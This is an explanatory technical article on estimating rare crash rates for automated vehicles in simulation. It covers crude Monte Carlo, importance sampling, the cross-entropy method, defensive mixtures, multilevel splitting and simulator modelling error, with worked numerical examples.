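# Accelerated simulation testing for rare crashes in autonomous driving, and the effect of simulator error

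## Why crash rates are hard to measure, and what a driving simulator contains

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that drives a car without a human driver. Because crashes are rare, a developer would need an enormous number of miles of ordinary driving to find out whether such a car is safer than a human driver, and just as many in a simulator that imitates ordinary driving faithfully. Researchers therefore turned to accelerated simulation testing, a family of methods for estimating how often the car would crash, using simulated traffic in which dangerous events happen far more often than they do on the road. These methods need fewer miles, but they estimate the crash rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate on the road.

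The vehicle under test is the car whose safety the tester wants to measure. Its crash rate is the probability of a crash per test, per mile or per kilometre, so the number means little without its unit.

### Human crash rates and the miles needed to match them

Americans drove about 3.29 trillion miles in 2024. Over that distance, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), a count by the US road safety agency, there were an estimated 6.18 million police-reported crashes, and 36,297 crashes killed someone. That works out at one police-reported crash per 533,000 miles and one fatal crash per 91 million miles. (These are crashes per mile of everyone's driving. Two cars that hit each other make one crash, so an individual car is in a crash rather more often than once per 533,000 miles.)

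The death rate is slightly higher than the fatal crash rate, at 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. It fell to 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), and to 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's November 2026 release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The rate is usually lower in the first half of the year than in the second, so the 2026 figure should be compared with the 1.05 for the first half of 2025.

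*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, calculates how many test miles it would take to show that a car matches rates like these. It starts with the most favorable case, in which the car kills no one during the test. If the probability of a death per mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the car's death rate is no higher than F, the tester needs that chance to fall to 5%, which gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F), or nearly 3/F. At the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. At the 2026 rate of 1.02, the same formula gives about 294 million miles, because a lower death rate takes more miles to demonstrate.

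Real cars will have failures, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to estimate its failure rate to within 20%. They then asked how far it must drive to have an 80% chance of showing that its failure rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, if that difference exists.

| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
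|---|---|---|---|
| To show the rate is no worse, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show the rate is 20% better than human | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the improvement were 5% instead of 20%, the 11 billion miles would become 215 billion.

Kalra and Paddock grant that the argument is very strong for deaths but much weaker for crashes of all kinds, since a large fleet could drive the miles in the right-hand column. The human crash rate in that column is also too low, because people don't report every crash. Kalra and Paddock suggest the true rate is nearer 382 per 100 million miles than 190, so comparing a car whose crashes are all recorded with the reported rate would make it look worse than it is. A fleet of more than 100 cars would need fewer years but the same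 number of miles. A change to the vehicle's configuration may mean starting the test again, as Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. It may therefore be impossible to gauge the safety of these cars accurately until a great many of them are already on the road, as RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes.

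### Crude Monte Carlo

Kalra and Paddock called for other methods, including simulation and accelerated testing, to supplement road testing. Simulation can run all night on many computers and nobody gets hurt, but simulation alone doesn't make crashes more frequent.

The plain way to use a simulator is crude Monte Carlo. The tester draws scenarios at random from the simulator's model of ordinary traffic, runs the vehicle under test through each one, and counts the share that end in a crash. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, set out how many tests this takes. Let γ be the true crash rate per test. Each test yields a 1 (crash) or a 0 (no crash), so the average of n independent tests has standard deviation √(γ(1 − γ)/n). Multiplying by z, the normal quantile for the chosen confidence level (1.96 for 95%), gives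 half the width of the confidence interval. Dividing that by γ gives the relative half-width, z√((1 − γ)/(γn)). If the tester will tolerate a relative half-width of at most β, then

n ≥ (z²/β²) · (1 − γ)/γ.

If γ is 10⁻⁶, or one crash in a million tests, and the tester wants 20% precision at 95% confidence, the first factor is (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, and the second is almost exactly a million. The tester therefore needs about 96 million tests. At the same confidence, 10% precision would take 384 million tests. At 80% confidence, the level Zhao and colleagues use, 20% precision would take 41 million.

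The tester should expect about 96 crashes in those 96 million tests. Kalra and Paddock require the same number of deaths to estimate a fleet's death rate to within 20%, because the calculation is the same. For rare events, precision depends almost entirely on the number of crashes observed, so crude Monte Carlo needs as many crashes as a road fleet does for the same precision, although producing them in simulation costs less.

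How long the tests take depends on the simulator. At one second of computing per test, 96 million tests would take a single processor three years but a thousand processors about 27 hours, which is feasible. A simulator that also generates camera images for the car is slower. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) built one for *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, and runs with a camera-driven car took about 15 times as long as runs without one. That would stretch 27 hours to more than two weeks. A crash that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many tests. Feng and colleagues put the total distance that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, had simulated by 2021 at 15 billion miles. That would be enough for one estimate of a human-level death rate to within 20%, with some miles left over.

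γ is measured per test, and a test in Zhao and colleagues' study is a single lane change in which a slower car cuts in ahead. Their recordings contain one such lane change every 7.64 miles, so one crash per million tests would mean one crash of this kind per 7.6 million miles.

### The four models inside a simulator

The crash rate that comes out of a simulator depends on four models that its builders put in, and each can be wrong.

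The first covers which situations arise and how often, including the roads, the weather, the speeds and the gaps at which other cars cut in. It forms the core of the base distribution, the simulator's probability model of ordinary traffic, which researchers usually fit to recorded driving. Zhao and colleagues fitted theirs to a University of Michigan programme that logged 34.9 million miles of everyday driving around Ann Arbor. The programme's 98 best-equipped cars captured 403,581 lane changes. Such recordings can miss some driving conditions, and researchers can filter out others. Feng and colleagues drew partly on the same programme but kept only highway driving at 20 to 40 metres per second, on dry roads, in daylight. A crash rate measured in their simulated traffic therefore can't reflect rain, darkness or traffic jams.

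A simulator also has to model how other road users behave. Feng and colleagues built a "naturalistic driving environment", simulated traffic in which the background vehicles (all those other than the one under test) act with the frequencies found in the recordings. Once per simulated second, each background vehicle draws one of 33 actions: a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and +2 metres per second squared. The draws are simultaneous and independent, and every lane change finishes within the second. Because braking is capped at 4 metres per second squared, no background vehicle can make a true emergency stop in front of the vehicle under test.

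Feng and colleagues checked their simulated traffic over about 20,000 kilometres (12,000 miles), and its speeds and gaps closely matched the recordings. They judged the distributions from two standard traffic-engineering driver models unnatural, but other teams had tuned those models to data from Virginia and Shanghai that Feng and colleagues could not obtain. The check is useful, but human drivers have only one police-reported crash per 533,000 miles. A good match on everyday speeds and gaps is little evidence that simulated drivers behave realistically in the last seconds before a collision. O'Kelly and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate drivers filmed on a Californian highway. They acknowledge that recordings of people driving among other people do not show how people behave around an autonomous car.

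The third component is sensors and perception. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides a typical system into four modules. Sensing collects data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), perception works out from the data what is around the car, planning chooses a path, and control steers and brakes. Many simulators leave out sensing and perception. The vehicle in Zhao and colleagues' study acts directly on the simulated gap and closing speed, so it can never crash because it failed to notice something. O'Kelly and colleagues instead supply rendered camera images and simulated lidar. This brings perception into the test, but the rendered images may not be hard to interpret in the same situations as real ones. Tang and colleagues note that real cameras are sensitive to shadows and bright sunlight, so a simulator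 that doesn't reproduce sun glare will miss the failures glare causes on the road.

The last model is vehicle dynamics, or how the car responds to the software's commands. Zhao and colleagues use a simple lag between the acceleration the software commands and the acceleration the car delivers, and they assume that emergency braking reaches 10 metres per second squared on a high-friction road. They based the braking system on tests of a 2011 Volvo V60, but warn that it may not represent the production car well. Friction is easy to get wrong, and an error can greatly change the stopping distance. A car travelling at 30 metres per second stops in 45 metres when braking at 10 metres per second squared, but needs 90 metres on a surface that allows only half that braking.

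How much the second model matters depends on the type of simulation. The simplest type replays a recording, with the vehicle under test in place of one recorded car and everyone else repeating exactly what they did. Zhao and colleagues cite two earlier evaluations of collision-avoidance systems that worked this way. The other drivers' behaviour is real, but it stays realistic only while the vehicle under test does roughly what the recorded driver did. If it brakes a second earlier, the car behind could follow its recorded path into the back of it, and the simulator would log a crash that an attentive driver would have avoided. In closed-loop simulation, the other road users respond at each time step to where the vehicle under test actually is. The tester can therefore let it drive for miles and depart from any recording, but the other road users' reactions now come from a model. Feng and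 colleagues and O'Kelly and colleagues both use closed-loop simulation. Zhao and colleagues' cut-ins fall between the two types, because the simulator draws a new cut-in every time, but the car that cuts in then holds a constant speed whatever happens behind it.

### Sampling error, modelling error and speed-up

A simulated crash rate differs from the real one because of sampling error and modelling error. Sampling error is the random error from running a finite number of simulations, n. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the confidence interval describes it. Modelling error is the difference between the simulated and the real world, which running more simulations does not reduce and the confidence interval does not include.

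The curve that Zhao and colleagues chose for their lane-change data shows the difference. The danger of a cut-in depends heavily on the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. They fitted the reciprocal of this time, which puts the most dangerous cut-ins far out in the tail of the distribution. Two standard curves, an exponential and a Pareto, fitted the recordings almost equally well (their scores differed by 0.23%), and they chose the exponential because it was simpler. The two curves can agree closely over most of the data and still differ in the tail, where the crashes happen and a Pareto curve falls off much more slowly. Running a billion simulations would give a very precise crash rate for whichever curve the researcher picked, but would not reveal whether that curve was wrong.

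Accelerated testing reduces only sampling error. Importance sampling, the main technique, draws dangerous scenarios more often and weights the results to compensate, so the estimate converges to the same answer as crude Monte Carlo, but faster. If the base distribution is wrong, that answer will be wrong too. O'Kelly and colleagues note that the probability their method produces is meaningful only insofar as the base distribution can be estimated.

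Papers in this field often report a speed-up, which is the number of tests or miles a baseline method needs for a given precision, divided by the number the accelerated method needs. The speed-up depends heavily on the choice of baseline. When Zhao and colleagues estimated how often a cut-in brings two cars dangerously close, crude Monte Carlo took 5,900 simulations and importance sampling took 364, a speed-up of 16. They report a speed-up of about 2,770 because they compare 45,300 miles of natural driving with 16.4 simulated miles. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from simulating only the cut-ins. A car on the road covers 7.64 miles between one relevant cut-in and the next, whereas each simulation covers about 70 metres. Any cut-in simulator provides that saving, even with crude Monte Carlo. The 364 simulations also exclude the search for a suitably dangerous distribution, which took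 about ten rounds of 100 lane changes. Counting those would reduce the speed-up from 16 to about 4.

O'Kelly and colleagues report two speed-ups for the same study: 2 to 20 times over crude Monte Carlo, and 10 to 300 times P over real-world testing, where P is the number of processors. With a hundred processors, the second speed-up would be 1,000 to 30,000, and doubling the processors would double it. The first measures how many more dangerous events the method produced, which is not quite the same as how many fewer tests it needs for equal precision. Comparing its upper value of 20 with the 20,000 at the top of Zhao and colleagues' reported range would misleadingly suggest that one method is a thousand times better than the other. Against crude Monte Carlo, Zhao and colleagues' speed-up for close encounters is 16, which is within O'Kelly and colleagues' range.

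## How importance sampling and multilevel splitting estimate rare crashes

Importance sampling speeds up crude Monte Carlo by drawing scenarios from a different distribution. Multilevel splitting runs simulations under the original probabilities, keeps the ones that came closest to a crash, and restarts them partway through. Both methods can reduce the amount of simulation needed by a factor of a thousand or more, but they can also fail without any sign of it in the results.

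### The importance-sampling estimate

Let x stand for everything random in a scenario, such as the speed and gap at which another car cuts in. Let f(x) be its probability density under the base distribution, and let I(x) equal 1 if the vehicle under test crashes in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. The crash rate per test is

γ = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx.

Now pick another density g(x), the proposal distribution, under which crashes are more common. Multiplying and dividing by g changes nothing:

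γ = ∫ I(x) · [f(x)/g(x)] · g(x) dx.

The right-hand side is still an average, but over scenarios drawn from g. The fraction f(x)/g(x) is the likelihood ratio, L(x). The tester therefore draws n scenarios from g, simulates each one, and computes

γ̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) L(xᵢ).

If the sampling distribution g makes a scenario 100 times more common, a crash in that scenario counts as a hundredth of a crash. Scenarios without a crash count as zero.

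The weights in any one run won't average exactly 1, and rescaling them so that they do is a mistake when estimating small probabilities. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, estimated a probability of 1% from 40 draws at a time, and rescaling made the mean squared error about 60 times larger. Unlike the plain estimate, the rescaled one also depends on the weights of draws in which the event doesn't occur.

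How many tests the method needs depends on how much the weighted results vary. Zhao and colleagues derive the counterpart of the crude Monte Carlo formula. For a relative half-width of at most β,

n ≥ (z²/β²) · (E_g[I L²]/γ² − 1),

where E_g means the average over scenarios drawn from g. If g is the same as f, every weight is 1, the average E_g[I L²] is just γ, and the crude formula comes back. A good proposal makes this average, the second moment, as small as possible.

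### A worked example

Suppose a cut-in has only one random feature, its inverse time to collision x, scaled to have mean 1. It follows an exponential distribution, so f(x) = e⁻ˣ, and the car crashes whenever x exceeds 12. The crash rate is then γ = e⁻¹² ≈ 6.1 × 10⁻⁶, or one crash in about 163,000 cut-ins. For a relative half-width of 0.2 at 80% confidence, z²/β² = (1.28/0.2)² ≈ 41, so crude Monte Carlo needs about 41/γ ≈ 6.7 million tests.

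Take as the proposal an exponential distribution with mean 12, so g(x) = (1/12)e^(−x/12). Now 37% of the tests end in a crash. The likelihood ratio is L(x) = 12e^(−11x/12), which at the edge of the failure region (x = 12) is about 0.0002, so 5,000 crashes there count as one. The second moment is

E_g[I L²] = ∫₁₂^∞ f(x)²/g(x) dx = 12 ∫₁₂^∞ e^(−23x/12) dx = (144/23) e⁻²³.

Dividing by γ² = e⁻²⁴ gives 144e/23, or about 17.0. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 41 gives about 660 tests, about 10,000 times fewer than crude Monte Carlo requires.

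For any other mean m above ½, the ratio E_g[I L²]/γ² is m²e^(12/m)/(2m − 1), so the tester can calculate the effect of choosing a worse proposal.

| Mean of the proposal | Share of tests that crash | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (crude Monte Carlo) | 0.0006% | 6.7 million |
| 2 | 0.25% | 22,000 |
| 5 | 9% | 1,200 |
| 12 | 37% | 660 |
| 100 | 89% | 2,300 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 21,000 |

Any mean from 5 to 100 cuts the number of tests needed by a factor of thousands. With a mean of 1,000, almost every test ends in a crash, but estimating γ takes about 30 times as many tests as with a mean of 12. Most of those crashes are extremely violent ones that hardly ever happen under the base distribution, so they have almost no weight. The crashes just past the threshold, which supply nearly all of γ, come up only occasionally.

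A proposal can also do worse than sampling from ordinary traffic. If its mean is ½ or less, the integral for the second moment diverges and no number of tests guarantees the precision. Owen (2018) warns in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy when done well, but can also give infinite variance. Nobody would deliberately pick a proposal safer than ordinary traffic, but with many variables a proposal can easily be more dangerous in some directions and safer in others.

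### Covering every failure region

The identity holds only if g(x) is above zero wherever a crash is possible under f. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, state the condition as I(x)f(x) > 0 implying g(x) > 0. If g gives some failure region zero probability, the simulations never sample those crashes, and the estimate converges to a crash rate that is too low.

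An exponential or normal distribution easily meets the condition because its density is above zero across its whole range, but this doesn't guarantee much in practice. Suppose the car in the example also has a software fault that makes it crash in a narrow band of very gentle cut-ins, with x close to zero, and that this band has the same probability as the first failure region. The true crash rate doubles to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The proposal with mean 12 makes these gentle cut-ins 12 times rarer than under the base distribution, so a run of 660 tests has about one chance in 3,000 of hitting the band.

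In nearly every run, then, the tester reports half the true crash rate with a narrow confidence interval. In the one run in 3,000 that hits the band, a single crash has a weight of 12 and the estimate is about 1,500 times too high. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible runs equals the true rate, but the tester has only one run. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes the same pattern for a proposal aimed at one of two failure regions. Such a proposal seldom hits the other region, and a hit there may have a very large likelihood ratio.

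The narrow interval is worrying because it can't reflect crashes that the run never produced. The tester computes it from the weighted results of that same run.

### The zero-variance distribution

Since the aim is to make the weighted results as equal as possible, one can ask for the proposal that makes them all identical. It is the base distribution restricted to crashes:

g*(x) = I(x) f(x)/γ.

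Every draw from g* is a crash with weight f(x)/g*(x) = γ, so a single test estimates γ exactly. In the example, g* is an exponential distribution that starts at 12 instead of 0, and every weight is e⁻¹².

However, the formula for g* contains γ, the number the tester is trying to find. The tester can still draw from g* by running crude Monte Carlo and keeping only the crashes, but the weights remain unknown and the crashes take as long to collect as before. Writing down g* also requires knowing I(x), or which scenarios make the vehicle crash. For a car controlled by neural networks, the only way to find out is to simulate the scenarios.

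So researchers look for a proposal that resembles g* and whose density they can calculate. They often build candidates with the exponential change of measure, which multiplies f(x) by e^(θx) and rescales the result. This turns an exponential distribution into another exponential distribution with a different mean, so the weights stay simple. Zhao and colleagues used this family in their lane-change study.

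### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method searches a chosen family of distributions for the member closest to g*. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

∫ g*(x) ln[g*(x)/g_v(x)] dx,

where v is the parameter that picks out one member of the family. Only the part with ln g_v(x) depends on v, and g* is proportional to I(x)f(x). Minimising the divergence therefore amounts to maximising E_f[I(X) ln g_v(X)], which means fitting g_v to the crashes and ignoring everything else. For exponential distributions, the best v is simply the average value of x among crashes under the base distribution. In the example that average is 13, because an exponential variable with mean 1 that has already passed 12 exceeds it by 1 on average. A proposal with mean 13 needs about 660 tests, the same as one with mean 12.

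To take an average over crashes, though, the tester needs some crashes. A thousand draws from the base distribution have only a 0.6% chance of containing even one. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, point out that if no draw crashes, the quantity to maximise is zero for every v, so the search has nothing to go on. They start from a distribution that already favours dangerous cut-ins. A more general solution, which De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, set out, is to begin with an easier target than a crash and raise it round by round:

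1. Draw N scenarios from the current proposal, which at the start is the base distribution, and score how dangerous each one was.
2. Set a threshold that only the most dangerous fraction ρ of them exceed, typically 1% to 10%. If this threshold lies beyond the one for an actual crash, use the crash threshold instead.
3. Average x over the scenarios above the threshold, weighting each by its likelihood ratio, and use that average as the mean of the next proposal.
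4. Repeat until the threshold reaches an actual crash. Then draw a new set of scenarios from the final proposal and compute γ̂ from those.

With ρ at 10%, and ignoring random error, the example takes three rounds. Under the base distribution, the most dangerous tenth of cut-ins lie above 2.3 and average 3.3, so the first round gives a proposal with mean 3.3. The most dangerous tenth of draws from that proposal lie above 7.6, and the second round raises the mean to 8.6. With a mean of 8.6, the most dangerous tenth lie above 19.8. This is past 12, so the last round uses 12 as its threshold and gives a mean of 13.

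With 1,000 tests per round, the search takes 3,000 tests, compared with 660 for the estimate itself. Including the search tests reduces the speed-up from a factor of 10,000 to about 1,800.

In an example, De Boer and colleagues estimate the chance that the shortest route through a network of five links, each with a random length, exceeds a given distance. Crude Monte Carlo gave 1.30 × 10⁻⁵ after 100 million simulations, with a relative standard error of 3%. The cross-entropy method gave 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with the same error and about 950 times fewer simulations: five rounds of 1,000 and a final 100,000. They report that it cut computing time by a factor of roughly 2,000. The method raised the mean length of one link from 0.25 to 1.69 but raised another only from 0.10 to 0.13, because lengthening that link did little to make the rare event happen.

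The cross-entropy method can only find the best member of the family of distributions it searches, and a single exponential distribution is a poor fit to a car that crashes in two unrelated kinds of situation. If the early rounds find only one kind, later rounds draw more and more scenarios of that kind. Richer families help, such as the one Huang, Zhao and colleagues build by splitting each variable's range into pieces and fitting a separate distribution to each. *A Versatile Approach to Evaluating and Testing Automated Vehicles* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) avoids the cross-entropy search and maps the failure regions before choosing a proposal. It tests 1,000 scenarios spread evenly over the whole range, fits a boundary around the ones that fail, and centres normal distributions on the most probable points inside it. In a two-variable example with two separate failure regions, one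 of them irregular in shape, crude Monte Carlo needed roughly 100 times as many samples for the same precision. Spreading scenarios evenly is practical with two variables, but the number needed to fill the space rises very steeply as variables are added.

### Defensive mixtures

Hesterberg proposed a simple safeguard, the defensive mixture, which keeps a share λ of ordinary traffic in the proposal:

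g(x) = λf(x) + (1 − λ)g₀(x),

where g₀ is the dangerous distribution the tester would otherwise have used. Because g(x) is never less than λf(x), no weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ at 0.1, the largest possible weight is 10.

Without such a limit, weights can become very large. Hesterberg estimated the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326 (which is 1%) by drawing from a normal distribution centred on 2.326. This reduced the variance by a factor of 37 compared with simple random sampling. But a draw of −3 has a weight of about 16,000, and when Hesterberg used the same distribution to estimate the variable's mean, the variance rose by a factor of 1,433. A tester would have the same problem when estimating average speed or braking force from the simulations used for the crash rate, or when the car has an unsuspected failure region at the safe end of the scale.

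Adding 10% of the original distribution raised the mean squared error for the 1% probability by only about a tenth. It reduced the error by a factor of roughly 80 for the opposite probability, that the variable stays below 2.326. Hesterberg generally sets the original distribution's share, λ, between 0.1 and 0.5.

The limit on the weights also limits the damage from a bad choice of g₀. The second moment E_g[I L²] equals E_f[I L], which can't exceed γ/λ, so the tester never needs more than about 1/λ times as many tests as crude Monte Carlo. In the running example, λ = 0.1 raises the number of tests needed only slightly, from about 660 to about 735.

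This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it is only relative to crude Monte Carlo. Only about 74 of those 735 tests come from the base distribution, and they will almost certainly miss a failure region with a probability of one in 163,000. To benefit from the guarantee, the tester would have to run millions of tests, which accelerated testing is meant to avoid.

Mixtures of this kind are still used. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a driving test that selects the background vehicle most likely to cause trouble and draws its manoeuvres from a weighted average of natural behaviour and a "criticality" distribution. The criticality of a manoeuvre is its natural frequency multiplied by an estimated chance that it leads to a crash. The zero-variance distribution has the same form, but with the unknown I(x) instead of the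 estimate. The estimate comes from a surrogate model, a simulated human driver used in place of the vehicle under test, so the quality of the proposal depends on how closely the situations in which the surrogate fails match those in which the vehicle fails.

### Weight degeneracy

So far x has been a single number, but in a longer simulation it may be hundreds of numbers. The likelihood ratio is then the product of the ratios for every number the tester alters, and a product of many ratios varies greatly from run to run.

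Suppose the example also had five variables that don't affect whether the car crashes, such as the speeds of vehicles on the far side of a divided road. Each is exponential with mean 1, and the tester, not knowing that they are irrelevant, raises their means to 12 as well. Each variable then multiplies the second moment by 144/23, or about 6.3. Together they multiply it by about 9,600, which raises the number of tests from 660 to 6.7 million, the same number that crude Monte Carlo needs. With a sixth such variable, importance sampling needs more tests than crude Monte Carlo. Raising the means only to 2 multiplies the second moment by 4/3 per variable, but 50 such variables still multiply it by 1.8 million.

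Real simulations easily exceed that number. In Feng and colleagues' simulated traffic, ten background vehicles draw 600 actions in a minute, so the team alters only a few manoeuvres and leaves the rest at their natural frequencies. An unaltered variable has a ratio of 1, which leaves the overall weight unchanged.

In a run, this problem appears as weight degeneracy, in which a few simulations have nearly all the weight. According to *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019), the variance generally grows exponentially with the number of time steps, and the largest weight's share of the total quickly approaches 1, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one simulation. *Monte-Carlo acceleration* (2017) recommends treating degenerate weights as a warning to draw a larger sample or reject the proposal. This is sensible advice, but the warning appears only if at least one draw lands where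 the proposal's density is too low, so the tester who missed the band of gentle cut-ins would have seen no sign of degeneracy.

Defensive mixtures don't solve the problem for long sequences. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) observes that they limit the ratio at a single step but not the product over a whole drive. With λ = 0.1 at each of 40 steps, the product is only guaranteed not to exceed 10⁴⁰.

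More recent methods try to build proposals that depend on the current state of the simulation. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) do this in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* because they think existing importance sampling doesn't scale to large state spaces and long runs. The ideal proposal comes from writing the zero-variance distribution step by step. Let v(s) be the probability that a crash eventually follows from situation s. The ideal proposal multiplies the natural probability of each possible next move of the surrounding traffic by v(next)/v(now), so moves that double the chance of a crash become twice as common. This requires knowing v for every situation, which would already give the crash rate. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare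 Event Sampling*, estimate v and the proposal together, using each to improve the other. In a toy grid world with a failure rate of about 0.4%, their method converged after about 550 episodes, compared with 19,300 for crude Monte Carlo. Its episodes were longer, so the reduction in time steps was a factor of 9 instead of 35.

*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse and Schlichting, 2025) addresses a related problem. A proposal should capture the correlations between variables, but the number of correlations grows with the square of the number of variables, and there are rarely enough simulated failures to estimate them all. The paper restricts the proposal to a few important directions of variation and tests this on tasks including an aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system.

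### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Splitting estimates the probability of a crash without using likelihood ratios. A car usually passes through a series of less dangerous situations before it crashes. If each stage is fairly likely given the one before, the tester can estimate each conditional probability with a modest number of simulations and multiply the results.

In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) apply multilevel splitting to an automated car changing lanes on a motorway. They run N ordinary simulations and score each by how close it came to failure. They then discard the K safest and set the threshold at the score of the last one discarded. To replace each discarded simulation, they pick a survivor at random, copy it up to the moment when it first crossed the threshold, and simulate the rest again with fresh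 randomness. The new simulation therefore gets at least as close to failure as the threshold. They repeat these steps with a stricter threshold each time until the threshold reaches failure. The estimated probability of failure is the product of the shares that survived each stage, (N − K)/N if every stage discards K, times the share of the final set that fail.

If every stage discards 10% of the simulations, reaching a probability of e⁻¹² takes about 114 stages, since 0.9¹¹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶. If we treat the stages as independent, each adds (0.1/0.9)/N to the relative variance, so the precision in the running example requires an N of about 520. With 52 replacements per stage, that makes roughly 6,400 simulations, most of them only partial, and a speed-up of about 1,000 over crude Monte Carlo. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024) uses the same arithmetic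 to calculate a lower bound on the number of simulations splitting needs. For an event with a probability of about 1%, the bound is 2,973 simulations, compared with 2,296 for a method that uses a surrogate requiring little compute to decide which scenarios to simulate in full.

Unlike importance sampling, splitting requires a simulator that can stop and restart mid-run with the driving software's memory intact, randomness that continues throughout the run, and a reliable score of how close each run came to failure. If the score is misleading, the algorithm may discard runs that were about to crash. If the only randomness in a cut-in is one number drawn at the start, restarting midway just repeats the same run. Subset simulation, a variant for such cases, uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to make small random changes to the starting conditions of the runs it keeps. Practitioners interviewed for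 *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing in industry, said they already use methods like these and named the large number of scenario variables as a key limitation.

Innes and Ramamoorthy compared splitting with cross-entropy importance sampling on four traffic rules. They counted rule violations, not crashes, as failures, and the only randomness was error in the car's perception of three obstacles over 40 time steps. They used 100,000 crude simulations as the reference.

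| Rule | Reference | Splitting | Cross-entropy importance sampling | 250 crude simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻² |
| No unnecessary braking | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 7.6 × 10⁻²² | 0 |
| Don't hold up traffic | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0 |
| Don't outpace the left lane | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 0 |

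Importance sampling failed badly here. For the rule about holding up traffic, the proposal produced more violations with each round, but the estimated probability of a violation fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy conclude that the proposal had concentrated on a small set of very unlikely violations, much as a mean of 1,000 does in the worked example.

Splitting's estimates were within about a third of the reference values for three rules. For the rarest rule, its estimate was seven times the reference, and the spread across five repetitions was larger than the estimate. That reference is based on only about five violations. The comparison with 250 crude simulations also favors splitting, which starts with 250 simulations and then re-simulates 25 at every stage. Reaching a probability of 2 × 10⁻³ takes about 59 stages, or nearly 1,500 further partial runs. The results were also sensitive to K. For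 the rarest rule, values that were too low or too high often left every surviving simulation with the same score, so the algorithm could not select which ones to keep.

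## How errors in the simulator change the estimated crash rate

Even a small mistake in the simulator can change the estimated rate of a rare crash several-fold, and importance sampling and multilevel splitting do not reduce this modelling error. Statisticians can measure or bound some of it, but only by making assumptions about how the simulator is wrong.

### Bias and variance

Let γ be the crash rate in the simulator, γ_road the rate on the road, and V the variance of a single weighted result. An estimate γ̂ from n tests has a mean squared error of

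E[(γ̂ − γ_road)²] = V/n + (γ − γ_road)².

The first term comes from sampling error, and the second is the squared bias, which comes from modelling error.

In the earlier exponential example, a cut-in's inverse time to collision has mean 1 and the car crashes when it exceeds 12. With a good proposal, V/γ² is about 16, so the sampling error is 4/√n as a share of the simulated crash rate γ. Suppose simulator error puts γ off by 20% of its own value. After 400 tests the sampling error is also 20%, and the combined error is 28%. The combined error falls to 20.4% after 10,000 tests and 20.0% after a million. A method ten times as efficient would need 40 tests instead of 400, which saves computing time, but it could not bring the combined error below 20%. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 4 million tests to match the sampling error that the good proposal reaches in 400, so the initial 10,000-fold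 speed-up is still very useful.

Bias also depends on how detailed a simulator the tester has time to run. In *Transfer Importance Sampling*, Winkelmann, Vasconi and Müller (2022) compared three simulators on a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out in front of an automated car. The most detailed one rendered a three-dimensional scene for the car's camera and took 90 seconds per run. A two-dimensional simulator ran the same planning and control software but replaced the camera with a statistical model of what it would detect. The simplest one also replaced the driving software with a few rules. The detailed simulator gave a collision rate of about 0.45% per run. Surrogate models of the two-dimensional and simplest simulators gave 2.4% and 26.4%, about 5 and 59 times as high. At the 2.4% rate, the bias of a crude Monte Carlo estimate exceeds its sampling error after about 60 runs.

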